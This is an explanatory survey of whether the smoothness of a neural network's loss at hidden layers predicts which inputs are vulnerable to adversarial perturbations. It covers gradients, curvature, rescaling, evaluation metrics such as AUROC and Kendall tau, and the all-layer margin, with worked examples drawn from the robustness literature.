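# Smoothness of the loss at hidden layers as a predictor of adversarial vulnerability

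## What does it mean for the loss to be smooth at a hidden layer?

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained neural network to change its prediction when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly by shifting the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Even in networks trained to resist such changes, an attacker can easily flip the label of some inputs but cannot flip others at all within the same limit on the size of the change. Identifying the vulnerable inputs normally means attacking every input, which is slow. Predicting vulnerability from the network's internal activations would be faster. One candidate predictor is the local shape of the loss at an intermediate layer, meaning how steeply the network's error rises, and how quickly that slope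 changes, when the activations there change slightly.

### The network, its loss and the attacks on it

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector of activations that layer $k$ produces is the hidden representation $h_k(x)$. Cutting the network at any layer $k$ splits it into an encoder $h_k$, which maps the input to the hidden representation, and a head $g_k$, which maps the hidden representation to the output. The whole network is then $f(x) = g_k(h_k(x))$. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used this form to attack each head separately.

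At the last hidden layer, known as the penultimate layer, the head is a linear map that gives every class a score, or logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the difference between the two largest logits is the logit margin. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers it is nearly always the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss only partly determines whether the predicted label is correct. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, because the right class has more than half the probability, and a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. In between, the prediction can be right or wrong. *When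 Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2025) therefore separates two definitions of a successful attack: one requires the predicted label to change, and the other only requires the loss to rise by more than a set amount. Lowering $p_y$ from 0.99 to 0.6, for example, raises the loss by 0.5 but leaves the predicted label unchanged. Since smoothness describes the loss and vulnerability concerns the label, the link between them is never exact.

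An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the model labels differently from $x$, where the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a budget, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. The most common measure of the size of $\delta$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The input margin of a clean input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label, and the input is vulnerable if this margin is at most $\epsilon$. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model classifies the clean input correctly.

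Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks. In practice, researchers get the ground truth from attacks, three of which recur throughout the literature.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. FGSM determines whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that does. If the loss were linear within the $\epsilon$ budget, no other attack within that budget could increase it more.

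Projected gradient descent (PGD), despite its name, increases the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) take many small FGSM-like steps, recomputing the slope after each and pulling the result back whenever it leaves the budget. They restart the search from random points to see whether it stalls. They also use PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs chosen to raise its loss.

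*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and one is a random search that uses no gradients. The network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under all four attacks.

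Measured robustness depends a good deal on the choice of attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, 13 of them had robust accuracy more than ten points below the published figure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that now reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack for more than 120 defended models. Even with a strong attack, failure to find an adversarial perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. Most experiments call a network "robust" when nobody has found one, but some networks have uninformative gradients that can cause an attack to miss it.

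### Slope, curvature and Lipschitz constants

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss changes along each coordinate, and its length is the steepest slope at that point. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, and describes how the gradient itself changes as the point moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue gives the sharpest upward bend, and the trace is the sum of them all. For a small perturbation the two objects together approximate the loss:

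$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) illustrate the effect of the second term in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. They then trained the network further on adversarial examples, which sharply reduced the curvature of the loss around the inputs. Accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The loss was now close to linear, so PGD's 20 steps had little advantage over FGSM's single step.

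ReLU networks complicate the measurement because their logits are piecewise linear in the input. The logits' second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and their slopes change only at the kinks between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compare gradients a finite distance apart, $Hz \approx (\nabla L(x + tz) - \nabla L(x))/t$ for a direction $z$ and a step $t$. The resulting curvature estimate depends on $t$, so estimates made with different steps measure slightly different quantities.

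A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function changes over a whole region, whereas a gradient describes one point. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $C$ if $\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le C\|a - b\|$ for every pair of points $a$ and $b$. In optimisation theory, a "smooth" loss is one whose gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant. This constant bounds the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses that bound to link smoothness to flatness. Work on vulnerability uses "smooth" more loosely to mean that the loss has a small gradient and small curvature near a given point.

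### Three landscapes with one name

"Loss landscape" can mean three different functions, and results about one of them often turn up as if they were results about another.

The weight landscape is the loss, averaged over many examples, as a function of the weights $w$ with the data held fixed. Most of the literature on "flat minima" concerns this function. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks with flatter weight landscapes have a smaller drop in robustness from training to test data. But the flattest network in that comparison, whose training was stopped early, did not have the highest test robustness.

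In the input landscape the weights stay fixed and $x$ varies. This is the surface that FGSM and PGD climb.

The hidden landscape keeps both the weights and the input fixed and adds a vector $d$ to the activations at layer $k$:

$$L(g_k(h_k + d),\, y)$$

At $k = 0$, where the representation is the input itself, this is the input landscape. At every later layer, an attacker who can only change the input cannot choose $d$ freely, because only some displacements are reachable through the encoder, and the chain rule determines which.

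Researchers measure several things on this surface. The simplest is the norm of the hidden gradient, $\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|$. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, show that, to first order, the worst vector $d$ of size at most $r$ changes the loss by $r$ times this norm. Which norm to use depends on the limit on $d$. For an $\ell_2$ limit it is the gradient's ordinary length, and for an $\ell_\infty$ limit it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Researchers can also avoid the approximation by running PGD directly on the activations and recording how far the loss rises.

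The alternative is to draw $d$ at random. Over random directions of fixed length $r$ in a layer with $m$ units, the slope term averages to zero, and the mean rise in the loss is about $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2m$. The Hessian's trace therefore describes the average response to noise, which can differ enormously from its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the worst direction. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain that the coordinates of an adversarial perturbation all push the loss the same way, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the slope along a random direction is typically about 2% of the steepest slope, so a layer can look flat under noise and still have one very steep direction.

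A budget of 8/255 has a clear meaning for pixels but not for activations, because activations have no fixed scale. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, so every input is as vulnerable as before. But the hidden representation becomes ten times larger, the gradient with respect to it becomes ten times smaller, and the Hessian becomes a hundred times smaller. Raw hidden-layer measurements are therefore comparable across inputs at one layer of one network, but comparing layers or networks requires some normalisation.

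This also matters in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they trained networks with unbounded activations against hidden perturbations of fixed size, the activations grew until the perturbations became negligible. Kumari and colleagues instead made the perturbation size at each layer proportional to how far actual attacks on the input move that layer's activations. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) stresses that weight directions also need to be normalised before comparing flatness between networks.

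Relative sharpness is a widely used quantity that relates to two of the landscapes. In the version that Walter and colleagues study, it is $\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_w)$, where $w$ denotes the weights applied to the penultimate layer's features and $H_w$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those weights. Low values mean a flat loss. The quantity formally belongs to the weight landscape, but because the weights multiply the features directly, some small changes to the features have the same effect as small changes to the weights. One can also compute it for a single input.

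### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The claim that a hidden-layer measure "predicts robustness" could be about clean inputs, attacked inputs or whole models.

Predicting vulnerable inputs means scoring each clean input to a single network by how likely it is that a perturbation within $\epsilon$ would change the network's prediction. Ranking models means giving each network one number and checking whether the numbers order the networks by robustness. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 1,300 CIFAR-10 models in this way, using measures of margin, smoothness and flatness to predict the gap between training and test robustness. Detecting attacks means deciding whether an input has already been tampered with.

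A score that works well for comparing inputs can be useless for comparing models. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes neither its predictions nor the order of its inputs by logit margin, but it makes every margin ten times larger, so the network looks safer relative to other networks. Conversely, the total size of a network's weights might rank networks correctly, but it can't rank the inputs of any one network because it is the same for all of them.

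Attacked inputs are another exception to the pattern. Walter and colleagues followed relative sharpness along the path of a PGD attack. It rose to a peak at the decision boundary, where the label flips, then fell almost to zero as the attack continued into a region where the network was confident and wrong. A rule that treats sharp inputs as vulnerable would classify the finished adversarial example as safe. Other attacks stop as soon as they cross the boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the resulting examples have small logit margins. But unattacked inputs near the boundary also have small margins, so the margin cannot separate the two groups.

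Theory also gives a reason to expect detection to be hard. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector robust to attacks of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to attacks of size $\epsilon/2$, although that classifier would be impractically slow to run. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The theorem does not apply to predicting which clean inputs are vulnerable, because no attacker has modified those inputs yet.

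### How to score a prediction

This literature relies mainly on three statistics, and an example with six inputs shows how they differ. The perturbation budget in the example is 8/255, and the score is the hidden gradient norm, with a high value taken as a sign of vulnerability.

| Input | Input margin (in units of 1/255) | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | vulnerable | 0.9 |
| B | 5 | vulnerable | 0.4 |
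| C | 7 | vulnerable | 0.7 |
| D | 10 | robust | 0.5 |
| E | 12 | robust | 0.2 |
| F | 20 | robust | 0.1 |

Kendall tau compares two orderings pair by pair. Six inputs make 15 pairs. In 13 of them the input with the smaller margin has the higher score, as it should, and in two (B with C, and B with D) it does not. Tau is the first count minus the second, divided by the total, or $(13 - 2)/15 = 0.73$. It runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, with values near 0 for unrelated ones. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) applies tau to trained networks rather than single inputs, to test how well a measure orders them by their generalisation gap.

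AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how often a vulnerable input scores higher than a robust one. Of the nine pairs with one vulnerable and one robust input, the vulnerable input scores higher in all but B with D, so the AUROC is $8/9 = 0.89$. Guessing gives 0.5. The mix-up between B and C lowered tau but doesn't affect the AUROC, because both inputs are vulnerable and order within a group doesn't count.

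The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of robust inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 95% of the vulnerable ones. With only three vulnerable inputs, that means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to B's score of 0.4. Input D, which is robust, is then flagged too, and the rate is one robust input in three, or 33%. This is often the number that matters for using the score as a filter, and it can be bad even when the AUROC is respectable. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the logit margin reached an AUROC of 0.83, but catching 95% of the vulnerable inputs meant also flagging 83% of the robust ones.

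## How does the loss at a hidden layer bear on an attack at the input?

An attacker changes the input, and the encoder turns that change into a shift in the hidden representation. How much the loss rises depends on how far the representation moves and how steeply the loss climbs in that direction. Measuring the loss at the hidden layer captures the steepness but not the distance, so it can rank the inputs' vulnerability in the wrong order.

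### From the hidden gradient to the input gradient

Suppose the input moves by a small $\delta$. The hidden representation then moves by about $J_k\delta$, where the encoder's Jacobian $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of every hidden activation with respect to every input coordinate. To first order, the loss changes by the inner product of this displacement with the hidden gradient:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx (\nabla_{h_k} L)^\top J_k\,\delta$$

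This holds for every small $\delta$, so the input gradient must be

$$\nabla_x L = J_k^\top\, \nabla_{h_k} L$$

This is the chain rule. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, forms this product one layer at a time, starting from the output.

The encoder's stretch at $x$, written $\|J_k\|$, is the largest factor by which it lengthens any small input change. With Euclidean lengths this is the Jacobian's largest singular value. A perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ cannot move the representation by more than about $\epsilon\|J_k\|$, which gives a first-order limit on the damage:

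$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\lesssim\; \epsilon\,\|J_k\|\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|$$

The norms have to match the attack budget, and the choice of norm makes a large numerical difference. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a maximum norm of about 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74.

Now take two inputs to the same network, with Euclidean lengths throughout.

| Input | Stretch | Hidden gradient | Input gradient, at most |
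|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient of the loss at the hidden layer is five times as large for input B as for input A, so by that measure B is more exposed. But the encoder can turn a small change to A into a hidden displacement ten times as long as the one produced by a change of the same size to B, so the loss at A can rise up to twice as fast as at B.

The product of the two norms is only an upper bound on the input gradient, so ranking inputs by it can also give the wrong order. A's input gradient reaches 2 only if its hidden gradient points in the direction that the encoder stretches most. If the encoder stretches changes in the hidden gradient's direction by a factor of only 1, A's input gradient is 0.2, and B is the more exposed input.

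Multiplying the full Jacobian by the hidden gradient avoids this problem, but the result is the input gradient, which one backward pass gives directly. To first order, the hidden gradient therefore adds no information about an input attack beyond what the input gradient provides. It can still rank inputs correctly by vulnerability if the stretch varies little between them, or if inputs with large hidden gradients also tend to have large stretches. The chain rule guarantees neither condition, so both must be tested experimentally. A hidden-layer measure might also capture the effects of the larger steps a real attack takes, where first-order estimates become inaccurate.

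*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) applies the chain rule at the logits, where the gradient of a softmax classifier's loss is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one has probability 0.99, this gradient is $(-0.01,\ 0.01)$, which has length 0.014. So a confident, correct prediction always has a small gradient at the logits, however sensitive the encoder is. But if a small change in the input can move the logits 100 times as far, the gradient at the input can still reach 1.4.

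The stretch is also hard to estimate. A common shortcut is to multiply the norms of all the weight matrices, which gives an upper limit valid at every input. On the CIFAR networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, this product for the whole network was at least $10^{12}$ and went as high as $10^{23}$, whereas the largest slope they measured on test images for an undefended CIFAR-10 network was about 14. Multiplying the norms treats each layer's worst direction as feeding straight into the next layer's worst direction, and it ignores the units that ReLU switches off. The product is also the same for every input, so it couldn't separate A from B even if it were tight.

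### Curvature and the term that ReLU removes

Differentiating the chain rule once more gives the curvature of the loss at the input:

$$\nabla_x^2 L = J_k^\top\,(\nabla_{h_k}^2 L)\,J_k \;+\; \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{k,i}}\,\nabla_x^2 h_{k,i}$$

The first term is the head's curvature, mapped back to the input by the encoder's Jacobian. The Jacobian appears twice, so an encoder that stretches an input direction by a factor of 10 can multiply the hidden curvature by 100. The second term comes from the encoder's own curvature, with each hidden unit's curvature weighted by the gradient of the loss with respect to that unit.

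For ReLU networks the second term vanishes at almost every input, because the encoder is piecewise linear. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out that the first term, known as the Gauss-Newton matrix, is then the exact input Hessian, when it is usually only an approximation. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that, as a result, away from the kinks a ReLU classifier's input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is at most about the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the loss around an image can therefore curve along only about ten of 3,072 perpendicular directions.

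Walter and colleagues write the same relation as a recurrence between neighbouring layers, $H^{l-1} = W_l^\top D_l H^l D_l W_l$, where $H^l$ is the Hessian with respect to layer $l$'s activations before ReLU and $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix that keeps the active units and zeroes the rest. If the curvature at the output is zero, it is zero at every earlier layer. The recurrence doesn't support their further conclusion that any Hessian-based sharpness measure is largest at the last layer. With one active unit per layer and a weight of 10, the curvature one layer earlier is 100 times larger. The curvature at an earlier layer depends on the curvature at the output and on every set of weights in between.

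A ReLU encoder's second derivative is zero at almost every input, but the encoder still bends at its kinks, which measurements at a single point can miss. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, study a family of activation functions that includes softplus, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha t})$, a rounded version of ReLU. Its second derivative peaks at $\alpha/4$, which is 0.25 for $\alpha = 1$ and 25 for $\alpha = 100$. As $\alpha$ grows, the function approaches ReLU and the peak becomes taller and narrower, but the area under it stays at 1. In the limit, all the curvature is at the kink. The second derivative beside the kink is zero, but the slope still changes by the full amount along an attack that crosses it. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) therefore defines a ReLU network's Hessian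 only under an integral, which includes the contributions of the kinks along a path.

With smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish, the second term remains at every input. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive it exactly for fully connected networks. A unit's curvature with respect to the input is a sum over all earlier layers, and each layer's contribution includes the activation function's second derivative and the square of the Jacobian up to that layer. Measuring only the head's curvature at layer $k$ omits these contributions.

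More activation curvature doesn't always reduce robustness, though. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different activation functions and found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's peak second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side of that range. The standard Swish function peaks at only 0.5. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall above 10 to a sharper weight landscape, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the input-curvature term. They also trained each setting only once.

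### From slope and curvature to the input margin

Slope and curvature describe how the loss changes, but the input margin also depends on how far the loss has to rise before the label flips. For two classes, the label flips when the loss reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Let $c$ be the distance from the current loss to that threshold. If the loss is exactly quadratic near $x$, with slope $\|\nabla_x L\|$ and largest curvature $\nu$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the $\ell_2$ input margin is at least

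$$\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|\nabla_x L\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

They derive an upper limit on the margin by replacing the slope in the lower limit with its component along the direction of greatest curvature. The two limits are equal when the gradient points in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples, where 1 means perfect alignment and random directions would give about 0.02. The upper limit is at most 2.3 times the lower one at an alignment of 0.43, and at most 1.1 times at 0.90. Under the quadratic assumption, slope and curvature at the input therefore determine the margin fairly closely.

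In a ReLU network, the input slope is at most the stretch times the hidden slope, and the input curvature is at most the stretch squared times the hidden curvature. Substituting both bounds into the formula shows that the input margin is at least the hidden layer's lower limit divided by the stretch. The hidden layer's lower limit comes from the same formula, applied as though the attacker could move the activations directly.

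Suppose that A and B both have a loss of 0.19, so $c = 0.5$, and a hidden curvature of 1. By the formula, the smallest harmful hidden displacement is at least 0.82 for A and 0.41 for B, so A looks twice as safe. Dividing by the stretch reverses the order, giving input margins of at least 0.08 for A and 0.41 for B. With slope alone, the input limits would be 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B. Including curvature raises the ratio of B's limit to A's from two to five, because curvature at the input grows with the square of the stretch.

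The accuracy of these figures depends on the quadratic approximation. Singla and Feizi replace the curvature at a point with bounds on the curvature that hold at every input, which turns the calculation into a proof. In some cases the calculation also finds the closest adversarial example exactly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it did so for 44% of inputs to a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four.

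### Rescaling a layer without changing the function

The earlier example multiplied one ReLU layer's weights and biases by ten and divided the next layer's weights by ten. Replacing ten with any positive factor $c$ also leaves the network's output unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, but the encoder's stretch changes, as the table shows.

| Quantity | After rescaling |
|---|---|
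| Hidden representation | multiplied by $c$ |
| Encoder's stretch | multiplied by $c$ |
| Hidden gradient | divided by $c$ |
| Hidden curvature | divided by $c^2$ |
| Input gradient and input curvature | the same |

The factors must cancel in the chain rule, since attacks on the input have become no easier or harder. A hidden gradient reported without the stretch can take any positive size, depending on how the scale of the weights is divided between layers.

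The usual remedy is to measure perturbations relative to the size of the activations. Multiplying the hidden gradient by the length of the representation gives $\|h_k\|\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|$. A tenth of this product is the largest first-order rise in the loss from a displacement one tenth as long as the representation. Curvature is multiplied by $\|h_k\|^2$ instead, and $c$ cancels in both cases. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020) applies the same idea to random noise, scaled to raise the expected squared length of the activations by a fixed proportion.

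This normalisation doesn't account for the stretch. If A and B both have representations of length 5, their normalised gradients are 1 and 5, and B still comes first. Kumari and colleagues scale hidden perturbations by how far real attacks move the layer. This does account for the stretch, but it requires running the attacks that a predictor is supposed to replace.

Rescaling units separately can also change how inputs within a single network rank by normalised gradient, even though the network's function stays the same. Suppose a layer has two units, and two new inputs, P and Q, both set both activations to 1. P has the hidden gradient $(1, 0)$ and Q has $(0, 0.5)$, so their normalised gradients are 1.41 and 0.71. If we multiply the first unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activations become $(10, 1)$ and P's gradient becomes $(0.1, 0)$, while Q's gradient is unchanged.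 The normalised gradients are now 1.0 for P and 5.0 for Q, which reverses their order. Multiplying each activation by its own entry in the gradient before taking the norm would fix this particular case. Training doesn't set the scales of units arbitrarily, so it is unclear how much this matters in real networks.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider more general changes of coordinates. They multiply the features that a linear output layer reads by an invertible matrix and adjust the output weights to compensate. Every input attack does the same harm to both versions of the network, but a hidden perturbation copied from one to the other generally doesn't. If the matrix is a random rotation of 512 features, the size of the copied perturbation's effect is on average about 3.5% of the original, and the perturbation is as likely to help the network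 as to harm it.

They found a similar pattern in ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Input perturbations transferred from one network to another, but hidden perturbations that fooled their original network mostly failed on the others, with occasional successes at the first layer. A rotation doesn't change the length of the hidden gradient, so these results don't rule out comparing gradient lengths between networks, but they do mean that a dangerous direction in one network's hidden layer has no fixed counterpart in another's.

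### Which hidden displacements can an attacker reach?

A harmful displacement at the hidden layer matters only if some small change to the input produces it. To first order, an input change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ produces the displacement $J_k\delta$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the encoder. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, these displacements fill an ellipsoid that is long in the directions the encoder stretches and thin in those it compresses. The norm of the loss gradient at the hidden layer treats all directions alike, as if the attacker could move the activations equally far in each.

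The difference between the hidden and input gradients is clearest when some units are inactive. Suppose one unit is active and another is well below its threshold, and the loss gradient is 0.1 for the active unit and 1.0 for the inactive one. The hidden gradient has a length of 1.005, nearly all of it from the inactive unit. But a small input change leaves that unit at zero, so its row in the Jacobian is zero and only the 0.1 contributes to the input gradient. Taking the gradient before ReLU rather than after it removes this error, but not errors from compressed directions among the active units.

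Methods that prove robustness face the same problem. Calculating exactly which activations an attacker can produce usually takes too much computation, so these methods use a larger set that is easier to describe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the rule they follow, which is that the set must include every activation an allowed input can produce, though it may also include others. If the label stays the same across the larger set, it stays the same for every allowed input. If the label changes somewhere in the set, that doesn't prove an attack exists, because no allowed input may be able to produce the activations that change it.

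A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, shows how bounds on a hidden layer can include points that no input produces. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation, which Fan and Li (2020) use for training in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, tracks only these separate ranges, so it allows both units to equal 1. No input produces that result, since $x$ cannot be positive and negative at once. If the head adds the two units, the true maximum is 1, but the interval method gives 2. Other methods train on "latent adversarial examples", which are harmful points from such an enlarged hidden set. Fan and Li caution that a lower loss on those points doesn't necessarily mean better provable robustness.

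Hidden-layer smoothness is therefore better suited to showing that an input is safe than to showing that it is vulnerable. Walter and colleagues prove that if the encoder has Lipschitz constant $C$ and the feature vector has length at least $r$, an input change of size $\epsilon$ moves the features by at most a fraction $C\epsilon/r$ of their length. If no feature change of that relative size alters the label, the input is robust. The Lipschitz constant must hold across the whole neighbourhood of the input, not just at one point, and a constant of $10^{12}$ would make the guarantee worthless. If some feature change does alter the label, that is only a warning, because there may be no input change of size $\epsilon$ that produces it.

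### The all-layer margin

A measure taken at layer $k$ also depends on the choice of $k$. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid choosing by perturbing every layer at once. Write the network as layers $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and add a perturbation after each one, scaled by the length of the vector that entered the layer:

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|, \qquad h_0 = x$$

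The all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the smallest combined size $\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\delta_n\|^2}$ of perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, one at each layer, that together make the network misclassify $x$. It is zero if the network is already wrong. Small perturbations at several layers can add up, so the all-layer margin may be well below the size needed when perturbing any one layer alone.

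A first-order estimate of the all-layer margin uses the logit margin and one product per layer. Each product is the length of the vector entering the layer times the largest factor by which later layers can magnify a perturbation there. The estimate is the logit margin divided by the square root of the sum of the squared products. With a logit margin of 4 and two layers whose products are 3 and 4, it is $4/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.8$. For smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma add correction terms to turn the estimate into a strict lower limit. That argument fails for ReLU, for which they state their results in terms of the all-layer margin itself.

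Scaling by $\|h_{i-1}\|$ doesn't fully solve the rescaling problem. Multiplying one layer's weights by $c$ and dividing the next layer's by $c$ makes the scaled perturbation needed to do the same damage $c$ times as large at the first of those layers and $1/c$ times as large at the next. The theorem partly offsets this with measures of the size of each layer's weights. The training method for increasing the margin instead scales each perturbation by the output of its own layer, so $c$ cancels.

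Their main theorem bounds the error rate on new data. With high probability over the draw of $N$ training examples, every network that classifies all of them correctly satisfies, up to logarithmic factors and a small remainder,

$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\text{sum of layer complexities}}{\sqrt{N}}\,\sqrt{\text{mean of } 1/m^2 \text{ over the training set}}$$

The mean gives most weight to the smallest margins. If 99 training inputs have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.1, that one input accounts for about half of the mean. But the left-hand side is an average over all future inputs, so the theorem does not identify which of them the network will get wrong. The theorem also concerns ordinary errors rather than attacks.

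In a 2020 competition, Morwani and colleagues used the all-layer margin to predict how well whole networks generalise, which is the task closest to the theorem. The score measured how much information a quantity carried about the generalisation error once the networks' training settings were known. On the competition's hidden tasks, the all-layer margin scored 2.50, compared with 1.34 for an estimate of the input margin and 6.51 for a measure of resilience to random noise. It scored 24.36 on one practice task but only 0.32 on another.

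A second theorem also bounds an average, the error rate under attack. It replaces each training input's margin with the smallest all-layer margin within the perturbation budget around that input. For a single input, this adversarial margin is positive exactly when the network classifies every allowed perturbation correctly, so determining whether it is positive is the same as determining whether an attack on that input can succeed.

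The definition of the ordinary all-layer margin $m$ implies a lower bound on the input margin of a single example, although the theorem doesn't. Any attack on the input changes the first layer's output, and a suitable $\delta_1$ can reproduce that change with every other perturbation at zero. If the network classifies $x$ correctly, its $\ell_2$ input margin must therefore be at least $m\,\|x\|/\|W_1\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch a change in its input. For an image of length 30, a first-layer stretch of 2 and an all-layer margin of 0.01, no input perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change the label. A small all-layer margin doesn't imply a small input margin, because the smallest set of perturbations that changes the label may include hidden displacements that no input produces.

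Using this guarantee requires a lower bound on the margin $m$, and Wei and Ma expect the exact value to be hard to compute. Morwani and colleagues approximated $m$ by gradient ascent on the loss, in effect attacking all the layers together. Any successful set of perturbations found this way gives only an upper bound on $m$, so if the search misses a smaller set, the input looks safer than it is.

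## How well do measures taken at the input and the output predict vulnerability?

A hidden-layer measure is worth computing only if it predicts vulnerability better than simpler scores. One forward pass gives the network's confidence in its prediction, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss at the input. A third score, CLEVER, estimates the input margin from the logits and many gradients sampled around the input. All three give some indication of which inputs an attack can flip, but a short attack often takes little more computation than the first two, and CLEVER takes far more than a strong attack.

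### The input gradient norm

To first order, the worst perturbation within a budget $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the norm of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much of a network's real vulnerability this rule explains. They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the training method (gradient penalties, single-step adversarial examples, PGD training) and its strength. They attacked every network with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range.

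Vulnerability was close to a single function of the average gradient norm, regardless of training method. However, the attack budget was only about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255, and small budgets favour first-order predictors such as the gradient norm.

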